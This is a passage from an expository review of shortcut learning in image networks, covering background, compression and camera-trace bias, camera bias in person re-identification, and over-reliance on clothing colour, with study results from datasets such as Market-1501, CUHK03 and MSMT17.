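Cropping more than halved both error rates, but the classifier still made over twice as many errors at new sites as at old ones. Re-identification systems also work on crops, so cropping alone is unlikely to protect them. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. However, the sites differed in lighting, vegetation and camera type as well as background, and the experiment cannot separate these influences. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, pairing it with pictures from the Serengeti to test whether a model still works on a different continent.

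In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated the background by editing pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups the pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Some of this success came from the size of the patch covering the object, which is a clue to what was there. A network trained on objects alone still scored about 23 per cent on the background-only pictures.

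A second comparison avoids most of this problem. The researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions show signs of editing, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background. The difference was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. For 35 per cent of the pictures, one network classified the original correctly but failed when the same object had a random background. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead.

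Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. To correlate bird type with background, they placed 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training images on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. Researchers score each of the four combinations of bird and background separately, since an overall average can hide poor results on the rare ones. They now use the dataset mainly to compare remedies for shortcut learning.

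*Gradient Starvation* reports the same kind of scoring for telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures show blond men. A standard network reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on average but 40.4 per cent on blond men, so its predictions of hair colour depended partly on gender.

### Traces of the camera and of compression

Camera settings and JPEG compression leave faint patterns in an image's pixels that people generally cannot see, unlike a beach or a coat. Ramos and colleagues showed in 2025 that these traces affect widely used image networks. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigate where this sensitivity comes from.

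The researchers first used Cramér's V to check whether the traces predict the label. This measure is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. Its value between JPEG settings and image class was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Both values are low, but networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

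The researchers controlled how strong the correlation was to test whether it causes the sensitivity. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then saved each training picture with its class's settings at a chosen probability, and with random settings otherwise. At 0 per cent, the settings are unrelated to the class, and at 100 per cent, every picture in a class has the same settings.

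They then measured whether a network encodes the traces and whether the traces change its answers. To test encoding, they trained a simple classifier to read the JPEG settings from the network's embeddings. To test interference, they classified a test picture by its nearest neighbours among reference pictures. In one run, only the references from the correct class had the test picture's JPEG settings. In the other, the references from the wrong classes had them. They measured interference as the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

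The camera task was to match a picture from one type of camera, such as a phone, to a picture with matching content from the other type, such as a digital camera. The wrong candidates came from either the query's camera type or the other type, and the difference in success between these two cases measures how much camera type interferes with matching by content. Person matching has a similar difficulty, because images from one camera tend to lie close together regardless of who they show.

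Encoding and interference both increased with the correlation between class and JPEG settings. At 0 per cent correlation, a classifier could barely predict the settings from the embeddings. It did better when the network had been trained on unmodified ImageNet, so even the weak natural correlation has some effect. Strong correlations made the network worse on ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures with the same link between class and settings, as expected of a shortcut. Training on JPEG correlations also made resizing, camera make and aperture easier to predict from the embeddings, so the network had learned to use low-level traces in general.

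These traces are readable in the early layers of an ordinary network and fade in the deeper ones, but they remain readable to the end in a network trained with strong correlations. When the researchers plotted two classes for a network trained with 100 per cent correlation, the classes were almost completely mixed, while the JPEG settings formed separate groups.

The second series of experiments used LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and looked at camera settings instead of compression. About 40 million of the images still have their camera metadata. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V) was stronger than in the collection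 (0.396), the same (0.255) or weaker (0.166).

Networks were trained from scratch on each subset to match images with their captions. Training on the subset with the stronger correlation consistently produced more interference, and training on the one with the weaker correlation tended to produce less. The network trained on the weaker correlation was also the best at recognising content, and the one trained on the stronger correlation was the worst. The results for encoding were less clear. Selecting the subsets also changed the mix of topics somewhat, so the differences in recognition may not come from the camera settings alone.

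The researchers also tried to reduce sensitivity to the traces without changing the correlations. One method, augmentation, disturbs the traces during training through random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. The other adds a layer to a finished network and trains it against a small classifier. The classifier learns to predict the JPEG settings from the embeddings, and the layer learns to transform the embeddings so that the classifier fails. Training alternates between the two. The table shows the results for one network trained on unmodified ImageNet.

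| Method | JPEG settings read correctly (chance about 17%) | Interference, JPEG | Interference, camera | Content recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial correction | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The correction used only JPEG labels, but it also reduced interference from the camera. Even with both methods, the settings could still be predicted better than chance, and the network's content recognition fell by 1.7 points. When applied to several released models, the correction did not reduce content recognition and sometimes improved it slightly. Augmentation also raised a network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. This is what one would expect if the network had been relying on traces that sketches lack.

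### Whether more data helps

Enlarging the training set does not seem to remove shortcuts. Networks trained on the larger of the two ImageNet versions were more sensitive to compression. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of size directly in 2020, with training sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose with size, but the accuracy gap between images with matching backgrounds and images with random ones hardly changed.

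They also divided their nine classes into 144 finer ones, reasoning that a network would have to look at the animal to tell similar animals apart. This narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Re-identification requires even finer distinctions, but this result gives little reason to expect that they would remove reliance on the background. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had a smaller gap, which the researchers could not explain. More accurate networks also tended to handle misleading backgrounds better, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone.

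In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by the distance between the object's class and the background's original class, as measured by image classifiers. All 35 models lost accuracy as this distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Given backgrounds alone, six representative models identified the missing object from 1,000 classes correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average. CLIP did worse than many others on backgrounds alone, but its accuracy also fell as the distance between object and background grew.

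The decline depends on how distance is measured, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves. Some backgrounds, more often man-made ones, even helped when they were less related to the object. Pasting can also leave artefacts, but the decline remained after the researchers controlled for several of them.

Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of one of the networks and found errors like the one over Ana's coat. Many image patches pointed to the right object, but the final answer was wrong. In 98.7 per cent of these cases, the right class was still among the network's top five. But in most of the extra errors at large distances, no patch showed much sign of the object.

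In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) conclude from other researchers' results that background bias persists in large models trained on images and text, and that scale alone will not remove it. Their own experiments show that information also mixes between parts of the same object. In one large pretrained network, the features at a bird's wing predicted the properties of its head almost as well as the features at the head itself.

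The LAION subsets are the most informative on this question because they were equal in size, yet sensitivity still changed with the correlation. A larger collection should therefore help if it breaks the link between cue and label, for example by adding cows on beaches, but not if it just adds more cows in pastures.

### Classes with few examples

When a class is rare in the training set, its photographs are more likely to share an accidental cue. Suppose half of all speedboat photographs show open sea. If a training set contains three speedboat photographs chosen at random, the chance that all of them show open sea is one in eight. With 30 photographs, it is about one in a billion. In practice, a small group of photographs often comes from one place or one photographer, which makes a shared background even more likely.

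Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, looked for this effect in a set of 100 classes, some with many examples and some with few. They trained one network on this set and another on a balanced version, then compared heat maps of the image regions that supported each network's answer. The maps were similar for common classes but diverged for rare ones. In one example, the highlighted region shifts from a speedboat to the ocean. The researchers treat this divergence as a sign of shortcuts, but the evidence is indirect. A network trained on few speedboats may also focus on the wrong region simply because it has learned to recognise them poorly.

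In re-identification, each training person is a class, so each class has few examples. Market-1501 has about 20 crops per person, and Wan and colleagues count a class as rare if it has fewer than 100 images. Learning a cue specific to one person, such as a poster behind him in every picture, does little harm to searches for other people, but matching by clothing works for everyone in the set. Adding pictures of the same people in other clothes weakens that rule, but adding more people filmed in the same way does not.

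## Reliance on the background and the camera

The evidence on backgrounds so far comes mostly from networks that classify objects or animals. In 2018, Tian and colleagues tested whether networks also used the background to match people. They edited the backgrounds of photographs in CUHK03 and Market-1501 and measured how much accuracy changed.

### Four versions of each photograph

A segmentation network separated each crop into person and background. The researchers then made four versions of both collections:

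- The original version leaves the crop unchanged.
- The mean-background version keeps the person and fills the rest with one flat colour, the mean pixel value.
- The random-background version puts the person in front of one of 100 pictures from the Internet.
- The background-only version keeps the surroundings and paints over the person with the mean pixel value.

The researchers merged the two collections for training because each came from a few cameras that recorded similar surroundings. They trained a separate network on each of the four versions and tested every network on all four.

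The network trained on original photographs lost accuracy when the background changed, although the people looked the same. On CUHK03, its rank-1 accuracy fell by 10.3 per cent with mean backgrounds and by 28.4 per cent with random ones. Elsewhere in the paper, a network of the same design scores 87.2 per cent on originals, 77.2 on mean backgrounds and 64.0 on random ones, a drop of about 23 points for random backgrounds. The same kind of network, given only backgrounds, still found the right person 5.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 1 per cent on the 100-person CUHK03 test that Zheng and colleagues describe.

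The network trained on backgrounds alone reached 37.1 per cent on the background-only pictures from CUHK03 and 25.9 per cent on the originals. Training on mean backgrounds helped with both mean and random backgrounds, but accuracy still dropped sharply on random ones. Only the network trained on random backgrounds did about equally well on original, mean and random backgrounds. On original photographs it scored 2 to 3 per cent lower than the ordinary network, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the loss of misleading background information.

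### How much of the drop is reliance

The drop of 28.4 per cent in accuracy probably overstates the network's reliance on the background, to which Tian and colleagues attribute it. The edited pictures were also unfamiliar to the ordinary network, which had not been trained on people surrounded by flat colour or cut out with a hard edge. Segmentation sometimes removes part of an arm or leaves a strip of pavement. Even a network that did not use the background might do worse on such pictures.

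Comparing the two kinds of edit partly answers this objection. Mean-background and random-background pictures have the same cut-out edges and segmentation errors, yet the loss was far larger with random backgrounds. The mean background is the same flat colour in every picture, so it may shift all the embeddings similarly and leave their order largely intact, whereas random backgrounds shift them in different ways. The extra loss suggests that the network responds to what the background contains, although Internet backgrounds may disturb it more than another street would.

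The objection doesn't apply to the result on background-only pictures, because unfamiliar pictures can lower accuracy towards chance but can't raise it above chance. If an ordinary network finds the right person 5.3 per cent of the time with the person painted over, it must be using something that remains in the picture. The objection doesn't apply to the 37.1 per cent either, because that network trained on the same kind of picture, but this figure measures how much identity information remains in these pictures, not how much an ordinary network uses.

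However, painting over a person with a flat colour leaves the outline, which can show build, posture and the shape of a bag. The correct image also always comes from a different camera, so the woman in the red coat will usually have a different wall behind her, which is another reason to suspect the outline. Tian and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds in images of one person are usually similar, but their experiment does not separate the effect of similar backgrounds from that of a similar outline. Replacing the silhouette with a plain rectangle would have removed most of this doubt.

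### Tian and colleagues' remedy

Training only on random backgrounds cost accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the researchers mixed edited and unedited pictures. Each time a training picture came up, the software replaced its background with probability 0.5. If $I$ is the picture, $M$ a mask that is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ a piece of another scene of the same size, the new picture is

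$$I_{\text{out}}=I\odot M+R\odot(1-M)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the values pixel by pixel. A pixel on the woman's coat keeps its colour, because $M$ is 1 there and the second term vanishes. A pixel on the wall takes its colour from $R$. For this purpose the researchers used 100 backgrounds from real surveillance scenes instead of pictures from the Internet. The same woman then appears in front of many scenes during training, and many people appear in front of the same one, so encoding the wall no longer lowers the loss reliably.

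They also added three branches to the network, one each for the head, upper body and lower body. A separate parsing network labels each pixel as one of these regions or as background. The main network turns the whole crop into 256 numbers. Each branch multiplies the early feature maps by a mask that sets everything outside its region to zero, then produces another 256 numbers. A final layer condenses the four lists into one embedding of 256 numbers. The main network still processes the background, so the masks alone can't prevent the embedding from encoding it.

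On original Market-1501 photographs, the main network alone had a rank-1 accuracy of 75.6 per cent. Adding the three branches raised this to 80.5 per cent, replacing backgrounds during training instead raised it to 79.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 81.2 per cent. Varying the probability of replacement between 0.25 and 0.75 made little difference, but preparing a fixed set of edited images before training worked less well than choosing new backgrounds throughout it.

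The next table gives rank-1 for an ordinary network and for the complete system.

| Test images | CUHK03, ordinary | CUHK03, complete system | Market-1501, ordinary | Market-1501, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 92.5% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| Mean background | 77.2% | 91.7% | 71.1% | 80.5% |
| Random background | 64.0% | 91.1% | 58.4% | 79.8% |

The complete system lost less than 1.5 points on either dataset. But it was trained on images of people cut out from their backgrounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from ignoring the background and how much comes from training on edited images. The better scores on original photographs don't have this problem, but those photographs came from the same cameras as the training images.

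### Why benchmarks hide the problem

Tian and colleagues argue that a single benchmark can hardly reveal background bias, because each benchmark's images come from a few cameras in similar surroundings. In Market-1501, which was filmed outside a supermarket, the cameras even had partly overlapping views. The training images show each person against several of these backgrounds, so a network can learn to ignore them. They don't include other backgrounds, such as a railway station, and testing on Market-1501 won't show whether those would mislead the network.

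The scoring rule ignores other images of the query person taken by the same camera as the query, but keeps that camera's images of other people. According to Zheng Lab's *Market-1501 Dataset*, the official page for the collection, the software ranks all the test images before applying this rule. The score therefore does not show how highly a model ranked the ignored images.

Suppose a system returns ten more pictures of the woman by the wall, then the stranger by the same wall, then the woman on the other street. The rule deletes the first ten, so the stranger moves up to first place and the query fails under rank-1. This penalises the false match more severely than an operator might, since the operator would see the right woman at the top of the list. But the ten deleted pictures showed how strongly the system favours images from the query's camera, and the score doesn't measure that. If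 the woman on the other street had come eleventh and the stranger twelfth, the query would have counted as a full success.

The final score doesn't show which camera the false matches came from. To investigate this, Iodice and Mikolajczyk (2019), in *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training*, removed images of other people taken by the same camera as the query, in addition to the same-camera images of the same person that the standard test already excludes. On Market-1501, rank-1 accuracy rose from 87.0 to 88.6 per cent and mean average precision (mAP) from 72.9 to 75.3 per cent.

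However, any smaller gallery makes a search easier, and the two researchers don't report what happens when the same number of strangers is deleted at random. If the cameras contributed equally, randomly deleting a sixth of the strangers would remove the top-ranked one in about a sixth of the failed queries. Failures made up 13 per cent of all queries, so this would affect about 2 per cent of them, some of which would then succeed. This effect could explain a good part of the 1.6-point gain. The rankings themselves are better evidence, because same-camera strangers appeared near the top more often than they would in an unbiased system.

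### Measuring camera bias

Camera bias is the tendency of images from the same camera to lie close together in the embedding space, regardless of who is in them. One way to look for it is to predict the camera from the embedding. Iodice and Mikolajczyk trained a simple classifier to do this for Market-1501, which has six cameras. Its predictions were correct 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. But an embedding can contain information about the camera without that information affecting the ranking much.

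Song and colleagues, whose 2025 study covers more recent networks, measured how far the camera determines which images end up together. They sorted the embeddings into clusters of neighbouring images, without using any labels, and compared the clusters with the camera labels. Their measure is normalised mutual information (NMI), which in a common form is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

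Here $U$ is the cluster of an image and $V$ is its camera. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about one label before the other is known, and $I$ is mutual information, how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. NMI is 0 if cluster and camera are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

For example, suppose two cameras each photograph Ana and Bea once. If the system puts Ana's two images in one cluster and Bea's in another, NMI is 0 with the camera and 1 with identity. If it forms one cluster per camera, the values are reversed. If it gives every image its own cluster, both values are 0.67, because each cluster corresponds to one camera and one person but there are more clusters than necessary.

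Even a perfect system can have an NMI above zero with the camera. If Ana only ever walked past the first camera and Bea past the second, sorting the images correctly by person would also sort them by camera. Song and colleagues therefore calculated the NMI between the true identities and the cameras of each collection as a floor. The table shows the results, multiplied by 100, for three systems trained on MSMT17. The people in PersonX are computer-generated, and each appears equally often in front of every camera.

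| System | MSMT17 (familiar cameras) | Market-1501 (new) | CUHK03 (new) | PersonX (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, trained without identity labels | 32.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| TransReID, trained with identity labels | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| SOLIDER, trained with identity labels | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Floor | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that camera bias becomes more pronounced on unseen data. The table only partly supports this. TransReID is 4.4 above the floor on familiar cameras, 7.2 on Market-1501 and 6.6 on PersonX, but only 3.8 on CUHK03. SOLIDER is closer to the floor on Market-1501 than on MSMT17. NMI differences are also hard to compare between collections with different floors.

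Distances between images support this more clearly. The researchers plotted the distances between images from the same camera and between images from different cameras for a network trained on Market-1501. The two distributions were further apart on MSMT17, which was new to the network, than on Market-1501. The network was trained with camera labels to reduce camera bias, so the correction did not carry over fully to new cameras.

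### Subtracting the camera from the embedding

If a camera shifts all its embeddings in the same direction, one can estimate the shift and remove it. Song and colleagues calculate the mean $\mathbf{m}_c$ and the standard deviation $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_c$ of all embeddings from camera *c*, separately for each number in the list. They then replace each embedding $\mathbf{f}$ from that camera with

$$\hat{\mathbf{f}}=\frac{\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{m}_c}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_c}$$

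Camera-specific normalisation requires knowing which camera took each image, but it needs no retraining or identity labels. Earlier researchers had used versions of it, and Song and colleagues set out to explain why it works.

Suppose the query shows the woman by the wall and has the embedding (4, 1). The stranger by that wall has (4, −1), and the same woman on the other street has (0, 1). The query's cosine similarity is 0.88 with the stranger and 0.24 with the woman, so the stranger ranks first. If the mean embedding is (4, 0) for the first camera and (0, 0) for the second, subtracting each camera's mean from its own embeddings gives (0, 1) for the query, (0, −1) for the stranger and (0, 1) for the woman. The similarity is now −1 with the stranger and 1 with the woman, so the woman ranks first.

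The next table gives mAP before and after normalisation for the same three systems.

| System | MSMT17 (familiar) | Market-1501 (new) | CUHK03 (new) | PersonX (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 29.8 → 32.2 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 8.4 → 13.5 | 24.7 → 36.8 |
| TransReID | 67.8 → 66.7 | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 57.7 → 65.8 |
| SOLIDER | 77.1 → 77.0 | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 | 55.4 → 63.4 |

All three systems improved by several points on every new collection, but the two trained with identity labels did not improve on familiar cameras. This is better evidence than the NMI values that camera bias does the most harm in a new place. SOLIDER gained 6.8 points on Market-1501, even though its NMI there was only 0.9 above the floor. Apparently, camera bias can worsen the ranking of images even when clusters form around the right people.

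Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) obtained a much smaller gain in *DART³* when they repeated the test with TransReID, again trained on MSMT17 and tested on Market-1501. They started from almost the same mAP, 42.9, but normalisation raised it only to 44.8, whereas Song and colleagues reached 52.5. The cause is unclear, though Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate separate means for queries and gallery images, which may explain some of the difference. Normalisation improved mAP in both studies, but the size of the gain evidently depends on details of the procedure.

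Bhattacharya and colleagues also think it unrealistic to treat a camera's effect as constant over time. Their method starts from the camera means and standard deviations and adjusts them for each batch of queries, so that the queries move closer to their nearest gallery images. In the same test, a version that leaves the model unchanged reached 51.6. They also simulated adding new cameras to an existing camera network by training on five of MSMT17's 15 cameras and testing on the other ten. TransReID's mAP rose from 34.4 to 35.0 with normalisation and to 36.2 with their adjustment.

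Normalisation again lowered mAP on familiar cameras, by at most 1.2 points. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that camera bias helps a network on those cameras, which would make it a shortcut in the strict sense. But the losses are small, and subtracting a camera's mean could also remove useful information about the people who passed that camera.

### A few dimensions carry most of the effect

To see why subtracting camera means works, Song and colleagues calculated the mean embedding for each camera in CUHK03 and ranked the 384 embedding dimensions by how much these means differed. Subtracting the means on only the 50 dimensions that differed most, about 13 per cent of the total, gave roughly half of the full gain in mAP, while doing so on the 50 that differed least gave almost none. When they started from the dimensions that differed least, they needed 350 to reach half the gain.

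For each person, the researchers then subtracted the average embedding at the first camera from the average at the second. On the sensitive dimensions, these differences pointed in similar directions for different people, so changing the camera mostly shifts everyone's embeddings in the same way on those dimensions. They found the same tendencies in two other networks.

Subtracting the camera mean accounts for most of the gain. On CUHK03 it raised the mAP of the network with 384 dimensions from 27.2 to 34.7, and dividing by the standard deviation as well raised it to 35.7. Normalising all the images together, regardless of camera, raised it to only 28.8. On Market-1501, the method began to help once the means came from more than 25 images per camera, and using more than 100 added little. With five images per camera it made results worse, so a newly installed camera would first have to record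 some passers-by.

### Camera bias in systems trained without names

Systems such as CC learn from photographs without identity labels. They cluster the embeddings, treat each cluster as a person, train on these labels and then cluster again. If the first clusters group images by camera, training teaches the network to keep images from the same camera together, and the next clusters repeat the error. When Song and colleagues trained CC on MSMT17, at first about 80 per cent of its clusters contained images from only one camera, and about 35 per cent still did near the end of training.

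They tested how much such labels harm training, using images of 500 people from Market-1501, each photographed five times by each of three cameras. They split the images of some people into three false identities, either by camera or at random. At equal label accuracy, networks trained with the camera-based errors always did worse than those trained with random errors. A network trained with random errors at 91.9 per cent label accuracy even did better than one trained with camera-based errors at 93.8 per cent.

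A second experiment used correct labels. The researchers built five training sets from MSMT17, each with 11,821 images of 1,041 people, and changed only the maximum number of cameras per person. Accuracy fell as this number fell, steeply when each person appeared on only one camera. The amount of data was constant, so the loss came from the link between person and camera, as the theory of shortcuts predicts.

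The remedy is to normalise the embeddings before clustering and to leave out any cluster whose images all come from a single camera. This raised CC's mAP on MSMT17 from 29.8 to 49.1. Leaving out these clusters excluded 63.5 per cent of the images at the start of training but only about 3 per cent at the end.

### Background, lighting and viewpoint

Cameras differ in background, lighting, how they record colour, and the height and angle from which they film people. A bias towards the camera is therefore not necessarily a bias towards the background.

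Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Foreground-Aware Network for Person Re-Identification*, used camera labels to find the background. People come and go in front of a camera while the scene stays, so a network trained to predict the camera should rely on the scene. One branch of their network predicts the person and the other predicts the camera, and a soft mask assigns each part of the crop mainly to one branch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the background regions also reflect viewpoint, lighting and camera settings. These affect the person's appearance too. Yellow street lighting, for example, changes the colour of a coat as much as that of a wall, so even a perfect mask would leave some camera bias.

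Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute camera bias mainly to elements of the background, yet their formula describes it as one scaling and one shift for each camera:

$$\mathbf{z}=\boldsymbol{\alpha}_c\,\mathbf{z}^{*}+\boldsymbol{\beta}_c$$

where $\mathbf{z}^{*}$ is the unbiased embedding. The formula fits lighting and colour better than it fits a wall. A person at the left of the frame may have a shop window behind her and a person at the right a hedge, although the same camera recorded both. A single shift can only correct what their crops have in common. The success of normalisation therefore suggests that much of the bias comes from properties of the whole image, or from surroundings that look alike throughout the camera's view.

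Song and colleagues tested some of these properties. When they darkened photographs of different people, the embeddings moved in partly the same direction, much as they do when the camera changes. The researchers then grouped the images by brightness, sharpness or crop size instead of by camera, and normalised within each group. All three groupings improved mAP, but grouping by contrast did not, because almost all the images had the same contrast. Dividing each camera's images further by crop size gave about 1.5 points more than using the camera alone, so a camera label doesn't capture all of the bias. None of the four properties measures colour balance, so these tests don't show how much of the bias comes from each camera's colour response.

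The direction from which a camera captures people also matters. The researchers sorted a sample of 4,387 Market-1501 images by body angle. Of the images from the second camera, 65 per cent showed people from the front, compared with 31 per cent from the fourth. The table gives mAP for normalisation by angle, by camera and by both.

| Normalisation | All angles | Front views only | Side views only |
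|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| By angle | 75.0 | – | – |
| By camera | 76.2 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| By angle and camera | 80.5 | – | – |

Knowing the body angle helped almost as much as knowing the camera. The gain from both together, 12.2 points, is less than the sum of the separate gains, 14.6, so the two biases overlap. But normalisation by camera added 7 points when every image was a front view, so body angle explains only part of camera bias. CUHK03 can't be used to separate the two because, according to Iodice and Mikolajczyk, one of its camera views shows people from the front and the other from the side.

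The same two researchers tried to remove camera information by training against it. They reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the camera from 44 to 27 per cent without harming rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501. When they reduced it to 22 per cent, rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.0 to 79.2 per cent. They conclude that camera features cannot be suppressed completely without affecting re-identification, although a different training method might do so with a smaller drop in accuracy.

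Balancing the training data does not remove camera bias either. Song and colleagues trained a network on PersonX, a dataset in which the camera is unrelated to who is in the picture. Normalisation still raised the network's mAP on Market-1501 from 12.7 to 18.8. The network was poor at recognising real people because it was trained only on computer-generated ones, but the gain suggests that camera bias can arise without a link between camera and identity in the training data. This may be because a network cannot learn to disregard kinds of lighting that are absent from its training data.

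Researchers still disagree about what to do with the background. *Background Matters Too* (2025) calls background interference a main challenge in re-identification, but criticises methods that model only the person. It proposes describing the person and the background separately in words and training the network to keep them apart, arguing that a network needs to represent the background to distinguish it from the person.

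## Reliance on clothing colour

A person walking from one camera to the next keeps the same clothes while the background changes. Every correct match in a benchmark such as Market-1501 comes from a different camera, so a network can lower its loss more reliably by encoding clothes than backgrounds.

### Why colour is easy to learn

The makers of the most popular datasets, such as Market-1501 and CUHK03, recorded each person within a single day, as Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification*. A change of clothes therefore never makes the same person harder to match, although a stranger may wear a similar coat.

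Clothes also cover most of the body, and many networks finish by averaging each feature over the whole crop, which favours cues that fill a large area. The network in *GreyReID* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, divides a crop into a 24 by 8 grid of 192 positions. Suppose a coat covers 80 positions and a face covers 4. A feature that is 1 on red cloth and 0 elsewhere averages 80/192, or 0.42, while a feature that is 1 on a certain kind of face and 0 elsewhere averages 4/192, or 0.02. Training could compensate by giving the face feature a weight 20 times as large, but, as with Ana's and Bea's coats, the stronger signal removes most of the loss first.

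Clothing colour also remains visible at low resolution. When software shrinks an image, it averages neighbouring pixels, so a patch of red stays red, while thin black and white stripes turn grey and a face blurs. *Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change* (Yang, Wu and Zheng, 2020) introduced the PRCC dataset, in which the faces that software could detect were on average about 30 pixels high and 25 wide. A standard face recognition system, which scores 99.28 per cent on a public test of face photographs, ranked the right person first for only 4.75 per cent of queries when clothes stayed the same and 2.97 per cent when they changed. Many of these errors may be failures to detect a face, which counted as wrong answers.

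Matching images by colour doesn't require locating the body. Yang and colleagues plotted colour histograms, which count the pixels of each colour and ignore their positions. Two pictures of a person in the same outfit had similar histograms. When the person changed clothes, the histogram looked more like that of a stranger in similar clothes.

### Tests on grey images

Qi and colleagues examined ranked lists of matches from PCB, a 2018 network that describes each part of the body separately. They report that most of the false matches near the top of the lists had colours similar to the query's, and call this "color over-fitting". They show sample lists as evidence but don't give a count.

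They then measured the effect of removing colour. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on colour photographs and tested it on grey copies, in which the brightness of each pixel is

$$\text{Grey}=0.299\,R+0.587\,G+0.114\,B$$

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the pixel's red, green and blue values. They also trained the same kind of network on grey copies. The table includes DukeMTMC-reID, another collection of people in unchanged clothes.

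| Collection | mAP, colour-trained, colour test | mAP, colour-trained, grey test | Rank-1, colour-trained, grey test | Rank-1, grey-trained, grey test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.5 | 24.2 | 46.4% | 79.8% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.5 | 17.7 | 30.9% | 66.2% |
| CUHK03 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 14.8% | 48.9% |

On Market-1501, the colour-trained network lost 54.3 points of mAP. Some loss was unavoidable because grey images contain less information. The formula converts both a red coat (200, 40, 40) and a teal one (40, 110, 100) to a grey of 88, so no network could tell them apart by shade.

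On the same grey test images, the grey-trained network ranked the right person first 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.4 per cent for the colour-trained network. The grey images were computed from colour ones, so the patterns and shapes behind the higher score were also present in the colour photographs, but the colour-trained network did not make full use of them when colour was missing. Heat maps suggest that a person's bag was one such feature. The colour-trained network responded weakly to it on some colour pictures, while the grey-trained network responded strongly.

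However, the 33.4-point gap between the two rank-1 scores doesn't measure how much shape and texture the colour-trained network failed to learn, because grey photographs were also unfamiliar to it. A feature that compares blue with yellow has nothing to respond to in a grey image, so later layers may receive combinations of values that never occurred in training. The network may have learned the cut of a coat, but in a form that works only when colour is present. Keeping its trained layers fixed and fitting a new final layer to grey images would have helped to distinguish these problems from a failure to learn shape and texture.

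*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) repeated the grey test on Market-1501 with six standard networks. Their rank-1 accuracy fell by 37 to 43 points when the query and gallery were both grey. The paper also tested networks trained on grey images. CASE-Net, which the paper proposes, learns similar embeddings for colour and grey pictures. AlignGAN was designed to match infrared to colour photographs, but was trained here on grey images instead of infrared ones. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for these two and two of the standard networks.

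| Network | Both colour | Both grey | Colour query, grey gallery | Grey query, colour gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 93.2% | 50.2% | 35.5% | 13.6% |
| DG-Net | 94.4% | 52.9% | 37.7% | 15.1% |
| AlignGAN, with grey training | 89.3% | 79.8% | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| CASE-Net, with grey training | 94.6% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.4% |

DG-Net and CASE-Net were almost equally accurate on colour photographs, but on grey ones DG-Net's accuracy fell by 41.5 points and CASE-Net's by 13.0. The 13-point drop is a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses from missing colour when it has trained without it. The other 28.5 points of DG-Net's drop come from its failure to use information that remains in grey images, its unfamiliarity with such images, or both. The estimate is rough because the two networks differ in more than their use of grey images.

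The standard networks did worst with a grey query and a colour gallery. One likely reason is that a grey picture of a woman in a red coat resembles a colour picture of someone dressed in grey, and a colour gallery contains strangers in grey clothes. If the gallery is grey as well, everyone's clothes look grey, so these strangers no longer match the query better than other pictures do because of their clothing colour.

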